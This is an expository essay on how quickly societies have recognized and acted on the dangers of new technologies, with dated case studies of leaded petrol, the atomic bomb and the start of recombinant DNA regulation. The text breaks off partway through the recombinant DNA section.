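# How reliably societies have noticed that a new technology had become serious

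## What it means to notice a technology in time

Societies differ in how quickly they find out that a new technology is dangerous. A chemist may describe a danger before the product goes on sale, and governments may still take fifty years to act. Sometimes they act within months, and sometimes they restrict a thing that later proves harmless. Historians and regulators study these cases to learn how well warnings work. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects fourteen case studies. Experts on each hazard had to date the early warnings, work out how people used or ignored them, and describe the costs, the benefits and the lessons for the future.

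Dates matter so much here because "the moment it became serious" is really several moments, which can lie decades apart. Five are worth keeping separate:

- First warning: the earliest credible statement, by someone with relevant knowledge, that the technology could do serious harm.
- Deciding evidence: the finding or event after which most informed people changed their minds.
- Official recognition: the date when a body with power to act first treats the matter as serious.
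- Binding action: the first rule, programme or treaty that people had to follow, or that committed large resources.
- Lock-in: the point after which nobody can cheaply reverse the harm, or the spread of the technology.

The recognition lag is the time from first warning to official recognition, and the action lag is the time from official recognition to binding action. A society acts in time if its binding action takes effect before lock-in. Whether a lag is too long therefore depends on how soon lock-in comes. A twenty-year lag may do no damage if lock-in is thirty years away, but six months is too long for a technology that spreads in three months. The dates do not always follow the order of the list. For example, a government that acts as a precaution takes binding action before the deciding evidence is available.

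Even dating the first warning takes some judgement. In the preface to its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. It dates a similar signal about CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but concedes that some people may see important earlier clues.

### The dilemma of control

Acting in time is hard because people tend to learn of a technology's dangers when they can no longer easily control it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. In his words, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are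 apparent, control has become costly and slow".

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only once people have built it into products, sold it widely and arranged other things around it. Those arrangements also make it expensive to remove.

In terms of the five dates, Collingridge's worry is that deciding evidence tends to arrive after lock-in. People can be in time either by learning about the harm sooner or by delaying lock-in so that late knowledge is still useful. Collingridge paid much attention to delaying lock-in. The remedies Genus and Stirling list from his work include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones. He also wanted decisions to be corrigible,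 meaning that people can find an error and undo it at a bearable cost. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of his argument.

The dilemma has exceptions. Genus and Stirling point out that knowledge of similar technologies may be enough to avoid the big mistakes with a new one, even before anyone has working knowledge of it. For example, a doctor can suspect that a new lead compound is poisonous without a forty-year study of it.

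### Four ways a warning can turn out

The five dates help to judge how a society responded to a real danger. But some warnings are wrong, and a society can respond well or badly to those too.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| Timely, costly action | Danger recognized | False alarm |
| No timely action | Danger missed | Danger rightly dismissed |

A miss is a real danger that someone warned about but nobody acted on in time. A false alarm is costly action against a danger that later evidence shows, with high confidence, did not exist. The table excludes harm that came without warning and dangers that experts still dispute.

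A record of reliability needs to count hits, misses, false alarms and warnings rightly ignored, because it is easy to do well on any one of them. A government could avoid every miss by acting on every warning, or avoid every false alarm by acting on none. Suppose experts raise 100 warnings, ten of which describe real dangers, and a government acts in time on eight of those ten. If it also acts on 45 of the other 90, only 8 of its 53 interventions, about 15 per cent, addressed a real danger. Someone who studied only the ten real dangers would think the government was alert, because they would not see the 45 false alarms.

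Most of the cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* are misses. The editors acknowledged this imbalance, and the second volume (2013) includes a review of about 80 alleged false alarms. For that volume, the agency chose cases on the advice of the editors and an advisory board. It picked writers who had already studied their subjects extensively, often through close involvement, and gave them seven questions to structure their chapters. This is a sensible way to get well-informed case histories, but it cannot yield a success rate because the cases were not drawn at random.

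### Lead in petrol, date by date

Petrol engines of the early 1920s "knocked" when the fuel ignited too early, which limited their power and efficiency. Kovarik (2005) recounts in *ETHYL* that researchers at General Motors found on 9 December 1921 that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knock.

The first warning came ten months later, on 11 October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the assistant surgeon general about "a serious menace to the public health". Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found the letter in the files of the US Public Health Service. Clark thought it highly probable that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and proposed relying on the industry's data. On 20 December the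 Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the industrialist Pierre du Pont whether anyone had considered the effects on public health. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered them very seriously, had no experimental data, and expected the average street to be free of detectable lead. Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923.

Of the 49 people at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the lead additive for petrol, five died and 35 fell severely ill in October 1924. This was a warning shot, meaning a harmful event that raises concern about larger harms of the same kind. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places then banned leaded petrol.

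Cumming called a conference in Washington, held on 20 May 1925 according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the 2013 *Late lessons* volume, gives the date as 24 May, but the official record should take precedence. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government recognised the poisoning. Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, called the discovery an "apparent gift of God". In Rosner and Markowitz's reading of the debate, most of the public health professionals thought a ban unfair without definite proof of harm.

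Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), a committee of seven scientists, reported on 17 January 1926 in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* that they saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol under proper regulations. They had studied 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and they knew this was limited evidence. They warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further research. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service never did that research, and the industry ran and funded every study of the additive for the next forty years.

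Collingridge's dilemma is easy to see in that winter of 1925–26. Sales had stopped, so control had never been easier, but no study short enough to meet the committee's deadline could have detected a slow poison. Ignorance is only part of the explanation, though, because doctors already knew that lead builds up in the body. Alcohol, which also prevents knock, was another option to keep open. Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting in October 1921 on a blend with 30 per cent alcohol, but by April 1925 he was telling chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available.

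Leaded petrol then became locked in during the 1930s. Kovarik puts its share of US petrol at 90 per cent from 1930 to 1976. He is more careful in a panel he wrote for Needleman and Gee's chapter, where he gives 70 per cent or more for about 1937 and attributes the 90 per cent figure to Ethyl's advertising.

The deciding evidence is harder to date exactly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the average American was suffering severe chronic exposure to lead. According to Needleman and Gee, independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution, which undercut the industry's claim that such levels were normal.

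The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave notice soon afterwards, on 30 January 1971, that it was considering rules on fuel additives, according to EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives for Highway Use* (1996). On 28 November 1973 it announced that, to protect public health, refiners had to cut the average lead content of their petrol to 1.7 grams a gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978 (EPA, 1973). The rule took effect when it was published on 6 December 1973.

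The industry challenged the rule in court. According to *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), a summary by the law reporter ELR, three appeal judges overturned it on 28 January 1975, and the full court vacated their decision on 17 March. The full court ruled for EPA on 19 March 1976 in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

By 1988 the lead in US petrol had fallen below one per cent of its 1970 peak, and Congress banned the remainder for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. EPA (1996) reported that lead levels in children's blood had dropped by 70 per cent. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries still using leaded petrol in 2002. It dates the end to July 2021, when filling stations in Algeria stopped selling it, almost 99 years after Clark's memo. The Algerian ministry had meant to go on until December, according to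 Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*, but the stocks ran out.

### How far the choice of dates moves the lags

If the conference of May 1925 counts as official recognition, the American recognition lag is two years and seven months, and the action lag is more than 48 years. Careful people could easily disagree about the recognition date. Cumming's letter of December 1922 suggests that he already took the matter seriously, which would put recognition earlier. But he opened the conference by explaining that no federal law gave his service authority over such a substance, even if it proved harmful. Anyone who takes "power to act" literally will therefore choose a later date, when EPA recognized the problem.

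| Date chosen as official recognition | Recognition lag | Action lag, to 6 December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumming's letter, 20 December 1922 | 10 weeks | 51 years |
| Washington conference, 20 May 1925 | 2 years 7 months | 48 years 7 months |
| EPA's first notice, 30 January 1971 | 48 years 4 months | 2 years 10 months |

The total lag is about 51 years and two months whichever recognition date one picks, but the date changes the diagnosis. If recognition came in 1922, an alert official had no means of acting, and the remedy would have been a law giving him some. Henderson asked for such a law at the conference. If recognition came in 1971, the government failed to see the problem for half a century and then acted fairly quickly. The total is the safer number for comparing technologies, and the lags before and after recognition mean little without the recognition date.

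The other dates can also move, mostly by less. Needleman and Gee count from Henderson's public warning in 1925 instead of Clark's private one, which shortens the total by two years and seven months. Binding action could be dated to 10 January 1973, when EPA ordered that unleaded petrol be generally available, but that rule protected catalytic converters, the exhaust-cleaning devices that lead ruins, so it is weak evidence that anybody had noticed a danger to children. It could also be dated to 1976, because EPA suspended enforcement of the health limits in February 1975 and did not lift the suspension until the following year. The choice of country also matters, because Japan was the first to regulate leaded petrol, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

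New York City is a difficult case for this definition because its ban on leaded petrol counts as acting in time but lasted only a little over three years. The city imposed the ban about two years after Clark's memo, with almost no action lag and well before lock-in.

The conclusion is firmer for the United States as a whole, where the federal health rule came 36 years too late even if lock-in happened as late as 1937. EPA's estimate that its limits would cost less than a tenth of a cent per gallon is only limited evidence against lock-in, because it depended partly on how many new cars would need unleaded fuel anyway. Lock-in also applies to the harm, since Needleman and Gee describe the damage to children as mostly permanent and much of the lead is still in the soil.

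Official recognition can also lapse. Kovarik reports that none of the attorneys in the 1974 lawsuits knew about the 1920s dispute. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had covered the bans sixty years earlier.

### Five cases to compare

Societies missed the danger of lead despite an early and clear warning, and this section compares the same dates for five other technologies under different conditions. Nuclear fission is included because a few physicists worried about a bomb before anyone had discovered fission, and governments responded to the warning by building one. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, is included because the scientists doing the work paused it themselves before anyone had come to harm. The ozone layer is the usual example of success, and it is a close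 comparison with lead because Midgley also invented CFCs. In cryptography, governments warned against the spread of the technology and many of its experts denied the danger, which reverses the usual roles. Social media is included because it is the hardest of the five to assign dates to, since researchers still disagree about how much harm it does.

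## Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1946

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus into two large pieces. It can happen when a neutron, an uncharged particle, enters a uranium nucleus. The split releases a great deal of energy and an average of about 2.5 new neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn, producing a chain reaction.

Whether the reaction grows depends on how many of the new neutrons cause another fission. Some escape through the surface of the uranium, and some atoms absorb neutrons without splitting. If, on average, fewer than one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus, the reaction dies out. If exactly one does, the reaction runs at a steady rate, as in a power station. If more than one does, it grows exponentially. A kilogram of uranium contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, and a reaction that doubled at every step would split them all in about 81 steps.

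A small lump of uranium cannot explode, because too many neutrons escape. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a larger ball loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass, which is the smallest mass that can sustain a chain reaction, depends heavily on the kind of uranium. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and therefore very expensive to separate.

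### A chain reaction without fission

Scientists had speculated about atomic explosives for thirty years before anyone knew of fission. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" (quoted in Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). But nobody knew how to make the breakdown of one atom set off the next. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said that talk of using atomic energy with the means then available was "moonshine".

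Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in *The Times*. According to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was walking through London when he realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a chain reaction. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard told the government there was a small but real chance of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

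British physicists were unimpressed, for good reasons. Szilard did not know of any element that would behave this way. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says that the patent contained many wrong ideas along with the good one, and that no experiment supported it. He calls Szilard half crank and half visionary. In the last days of 1938, Szilard gave up on indium, one of his candidate elements, and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

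Szilard had relevant knowledge and described the danger correctly in 1934, but his warning depended on a reaction that might not have existed. It is therefore debatable whether the first warning dates from 1934. Early 1939 is a safer date, because by then he could point to fission.

### Four years of misread experiments

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began splitting uranium in 1934 without knowing it. They bombarded it with neutrons, hoping to make heavier elements, and found more kinds of radioactivity than they expected. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that physicists believed a neutron could knock nothing larger out of a nucleus than an alpha particle, which is two protons and two neutrons. Fermi therefore compared one of his products only with elements 86 through 92, the last of which is uranium. It matched none of them, so he concluded that he had made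 an element heavier than uranium.

That same year, the German chemist Ida Noddack objected that Fermi had not ruled out the possibility that "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (as translated in Physics Today's *Explaining a few discoveries*). She sent copies to Fermi and to Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, but neither followed up on the idea. Noddack had no experiment to support it. Fermi's colleague Emilio Segrè later suggested that she had lost credibility over a disputed claim to have discovered element 43. *Ida Noddack and the trouble with element 43* also mentions the barriers she faced as a woman.

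Her suggestion would have been easy to test. Fermi ran almost the right experiment, but the aluminium foil he had wrapped around his uranium to block its natural radiation also stopped the fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large electrical pulses that fission produces and blamed their equipment. In 1936 Hahn's colleague Fritz Strassmann thought he had found barium, element 56, in irradiated uranium, and the physicist Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away. Hahn and Strassmann found barium again in December 1938 and this time could not explain it away. Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out with her nephew Otto Frisch that the nucleus had split in two.

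By the end of 1934 Szilard had thought of the chain reaction and Noddack had thought of fission, but Szilard never saw Noddack's paper, which appeared in a journal that few physicists read. Pearson is sure that Szilard would have pursued the idea if he had seen it. It may be lucky that he did not. Pearson suggests that if physicists had found fission a few years earlier, the war might have gone nuclear sooner, or fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented the war and left the Nazis in power.

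### Several physicists see the bomb at once

Once fission was public, other physicists thought of the chain reaction within days. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts two people who had thought of it in the previous six years, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California then came up with it independently within about a week. Badash and colleagues add John Dunning of Columbia University, whose notebook for 26 January 1939 mentions a "self perpetuating neutron reaction". He also wrote that he had been considering one since 1932–35, so Ord's count of two may be too low. Oppenheimer had at first "proved" that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission on a screen, and he was soon talking about bombs. Szilard cabled London that he wanted to keep his patent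 after all.

Few of the physicists expected a bomb soon. Fermi is said to have estimated the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would make in Manhattan, but he thought fission would release too few neutrons for such an explosion. Frisch reasoned that a chain reaction must be impossible, since uranium deposits still existed. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists assumed that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation.

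The public could also read about the possibility. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* cites a *New York Times* headline of 30 April 1939, "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast". If recognition is dated by press coverage, it came more than three years before the United States committed serious money.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Szilard, now in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on chain reactions. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, replied "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if physicists in New York agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported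 in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Fermi gave way to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. Szilard's friends then proposed a wider arrangement in which physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted it would work.

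The French refused. They cabled around 5 April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. That work concerned only the neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. According to Weart, the French also refused because Joliot-Curie believed in open science, his team needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, and the appeal seemed to come from two refugees rather than from Fermi or Bohr. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission.

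The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany three scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The Germans held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, one week after the paper appeared.

Weart thinks the campaign nearly succeeded. Badash and colleagues are more sceptical about self-censorship, because scientists so often make the same discovery independently. So many people thought of the chain reaction that winter that a pact would probably have gained months rather than years. Still, the paper directly prompted the German letters, and a few months might have mattered in 1939.

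A narrower effort at secrecy in 1940 worked better. Fermi had measured how few neutrons graphite absorbs, which showed that graphite could slow neutrons down in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to hold the result back. German scientists got their own measurement wrong and had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper on how to make a new element, later named plutonium, that would be much easier to purify than uranium-235. By that summer, a committee of physicists was screening all American papers on fission.

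*New report*, the research institute MIRI's summary of Katja Grace's longer study of Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project. The evidence from graphite is mixed, however. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Secrecy also had a drawback, because Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists vanished from the journals.

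### Five governments start programmes

All five major powers in the war had a programme of some kind by 1941. Ord's comparison shows that an early start made little difference.

| Country | Early official step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | War Office project, April 1939 | Promising reactor experiment in April 1942, but never a working reactor |
| Soviet Union | Official programme, 1939 | Much lower priority after the German invasion of 1941; about 20 scientists in 1943 |
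| United States | Uranium Committee, October 1939 | Little money until September 1942; bombs in 1945 |
| Britain | Committee on the bomb, 1940 | Key calculations, then partnership with the Americans |
| Japan | Programme of about 100 researchers, 1941 | Shortage of uranium; no bomb |

Germany had the industrial capacity to build a bomb, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. But it had lost many of its best physicists, and those who remained did not press their case. Werner Heisenberg realized after the war that the 1942 experiment would have justified asking for a far bigger programme.

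### From tonnes to kilograms

Much of the early doubt about a bomb concerned its size. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published a critical mass estimate of 44 tons for a bare ball, or 13 tons if a surrounding shell reflected neutrons back into it. No aircraft of the time could have carried a bomb that heavy. According to Weart, physicists then imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating out much uranium-235. Ord's description of Perrin's figures as being for uranium-235 is therefore doubtful.

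Around February 1940, Frisch, by then at the University of Birmingham, asked his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235. Peierls had already published a formula for the critical mass, without numbers. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, they assumed that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons. They also assumed a fission cross-section, which measures how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. On these figures, a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres before it hit a nucleus. The critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a ball of that size would weigh about 600 grams. They suggested a bomb of about one kilogram.

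They also saw that the bomb had to use fast neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, but the heat from a chain reaction that relied on them would push the uranium apart before much of it had reacted.

Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) gives a modern value of about 46 kilograms for the critical mass and attributes Frisch and Peierls's much lower figure to an overestimate of the cross-section. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so a cross-section just over four times too large makes the mass 77 times too small. Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges the analysis sound. The practical conclusion was also right, because an aeroplane can easily carry 46 kilograms of uranium.

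The error may even have strengthened the warning. In the text reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Frisch and Peierls told the government that the cost of separating the uranium was "certainly not prohibitive". They might have been less confident if they had known that a bomb needed dozens of times more of it than they had estimated.

Mark Oliphant, the head of Frisch and Peierls's department, passed their memorandum to the government's scientific committee on air warfare, which asked Thomson to investigate. His group became known as the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls could not be members because they were refugees, so Thomson made them consultants. The committee reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable. Ord compares its estimates with what happened.

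| | MAUD report, 1941 | American uranium bomb, 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in each bomb | 10 kg | About 51 kg |
| Explosive power | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons |
| Cost of the plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |

The committee's report badly underestimated the cost of a bomb, but it was right that a bomb was possible. Most American scientists still needed convincing of that.

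### The American delay

American officials first heard about fission in March 1939, when Columbia arranged for Fermi to speak to the Navy. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* says the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt is dated 2 August. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to the White House, presented it in October. Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards. The committee first met on 21 October, according to the Nuclear Museum, and soon recommended buying uranium oxide for research.

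The committee then did very little. When Szilard raised the question of secrecy in April 1940, an admiral observing the meeting suggested that the scientists might censor themselves. The American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb until the British explained the idea. Wellerstein says that by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

Briggs filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. When he found out, he took the results directly to Ernest Lawrence, a prominent physicist at Berkeley. The two argued for a bigger programme and won over Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. In October 1941 Bush went to Roosevelt, who approved a major expansion of the research.

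The government took almost another year to commit fully. Ord dates this to September 1942, when Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge and the project received top priority for supplies. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before that and about $1.8 billion, 120 times as much, in the three years after. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people.

### Whether the Einstein letter mattered

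According to MIRI's summary of Grace's study, the committee set up in response to Einstein's letter does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of work on the bomb, although popular histories often begin the Manhattan Project with that letter. In his interview with Grace, Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived at a different time if Einstein had never written. He thinks another part of the government, such as the Naval Research Laboratory, would have formed a similar committee, though he admits that this is speculative.

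Hargittai disagrees and writes that the letter "eventually led to" the Manhattan Project. Ord takes a position in between, giving Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved but crediting Oliphant and Lawrence with securing its major commitment.

Grace and Wellerstein have the better case. Hargittai is right about the order of events but does not show that the first event caused the last. The money arrived only after the British report had bypassed the committee. Wellerstein himself mentions the best argument for the letter, which is that the committee involved several scientists who might otherwise have been busy with other war work.

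The date of official recognition is uncertain, because the United States had a committee in October 1939 but it is hard to argue that the government treated the bomb as serious before October 1941. The total lag from Szilard's letter to Joliot-Curie to September 1942 was three years and seven months, compared with 51 years for lead in petrol. Fear of a German bomb explains much of the difference, and so does the kind of action involved, since a government at war will pay for a weapon more readily than it will restrict a product.

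### A second recognition: international control

People could recognize that a bomb was possible without realizing that the world would need to control it. Reed notes that Frisch and Peierls saw a counter-threat as the only effective reply to a German bomb. In 1941 Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss it. Ord considers this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking on the subject came from scientists.

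Some physicists considered how to control atomic weapons before any had been used. On 14 January 1944 Szilard wrote to Bush that the world's uranium deposits needed rigid control, by force if necessary. He added that this would hardly be politically possible until atomic bombs had been used in the war and the public had understood their power. In the same year Bohr urged the Allies to avoid an arms race by bringing in the Soviet Union as a partner before they used the bomb. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand.

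A group of Chicago scientists under James Franck made a related argument in the Franck Report of June 1945. *Case study* (Smith, 1976) describes their concern that an unannounced attack on Japan would deprive the United States of the moral authority it needed to negotiate controls. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first. A panel that included Fermi and Oppenheimer reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would make Japan surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman on 17 July, but it never reached him.

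According to Wellerstein, support for international control became common after Hiroshima, even among military men. Bush told Truman in late September 1945 that the choice was between a secret arms race and international collaboration. In November the United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Chester Barnard and four other consultants wrote for the State Department, proposed that an international agency own or manage all the dangerous activities, from uranium mines onwards.

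Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties that no country could veto. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The plan was never adopted.

| | A bomb could be built | Bombs needed international control |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 2 February 1939 (or 1934, with the patent) | January 1944 |
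| Deciding evidence | MAUD report, July 1941 | Hiroshima, August 1945 |
| Official recognition, United States | October 1941 (or October 1939) | November 1945 |
| Binding action | September 1942 | March 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Lock-in | April 1939, for the basic knowledge | August 1949 at the latest, first Soviet test |

The lock-in date for international control could be much earlier than 1949. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima, and by October 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to stop when it already knew how to proceed. Bohr's proposal came earlier and would have given away little, because Soviet spies were already obtaining the secrets. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the proposal would have prevented an arms race. By the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty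 took effect, Britain, France and China had also tested bombs.

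## Recombinant DNA and mirror life

In July 1974 eleven biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Their colleagues complied, whereas in 1939 Leo Szilard could not get a small group of physicists to hold back their papers.

The joining relies on enzymes that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. One of them, EcoRI, leaves a short single strand at each cut end. These "sticky" ends let any two pieces cut by EcoRI pair up, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium. A second enzyme then seals the join. Scientists can use this method to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Once a bacterium has taken up the plasmid, its descendants carry the gene too.

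### A tumour virus in gut bacteria

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry new genes into animal cells. SV40 can make human cells in a laboratory dish malignant. While his group worked on the method, Berg suggested that his student Janet Mertz put SV40's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to see whether the bacteria would take on any of the virus's traits.

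Microbiologists who heard of the plan feared that a laboratory worker might swallow some of the bacteria. These might pass the viral genes to the worker's own gut bacteria, which might then spread to other people and cause cancer. Nobody knew whether any of these steps could happen. Most biologists believed that the laboratory strain, K12, could no longer live outside a dish, according to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010).

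Mertz described the experiment at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1971. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, told her and the other students to think about what they should do and not just what they could do, then raised the matter with Berg. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he dropped the experiment in early 1972 after talking to other scientists. Later that year his group joined bacterial DNA to SV40 in a test tube and went no further.

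The first objections came from people in neighbouring fields who knew the usual procedures for avoiding infection. Norman Zinder, a microbiologist quoted by Peterson, recalled that most of the early researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know these procedures. It is therefore only roughly right to say, as people often do, that the researchers noticed the danger in their own work.

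### From a private objection to a moratorium

Berg's method was slow and difficult. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler one, which in Berg's words "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Boyer described it that June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) recounts that the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a group to study the hazards. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a public letter. The Academy formed a committee and put Berg in charge.

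Scientists were meanwhile telephoning Berg for materials, and some described what he called "some kind of horror experiment". He asked whether they had thought about the risks and found that they had not. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure, published a letter in *Science*. They asked scientists to put off experiments that might produce antibiotic-resistant, toxic or cancer-causing organisms until an international meeting could be held to discuss them.

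Grace reports that everyone complied. The signatories were among the most respected people in the field, and the pause had a foreseeable end. They also had an easier task than Szilard, because none of them thought an enemy was using the same results to build a weapon.

More than 140 scientists from 16 countries met in late February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. For three days they could not agree on which experiments were dangerous. On the last evening several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which according to Berg "put the fear of God into the audience". The organizers wrote a proposal overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning. Research could resume, with experiments sorted into four classes of risk and stricter precautions for each higher class.

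Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, voted against. Watson already regretted signing the 1974 letter, and he complained that nobody could measure the risks. Berg agreed that the risks were hard to assess but thought nobody could ignore them. Neither side could point to a case of harm. Bernard Davis, a microbiologist, argued from natural selection that the new organisms would be too feeble to spread. Others tried to imagine what would happen if gut bacteria changed all over the world. Grace notes that the participants probably lacked the knowledge of infectious disease and epidemiology needed to assess such scenarios.

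### Containment and the 1976 guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines combined two kinds of containment.

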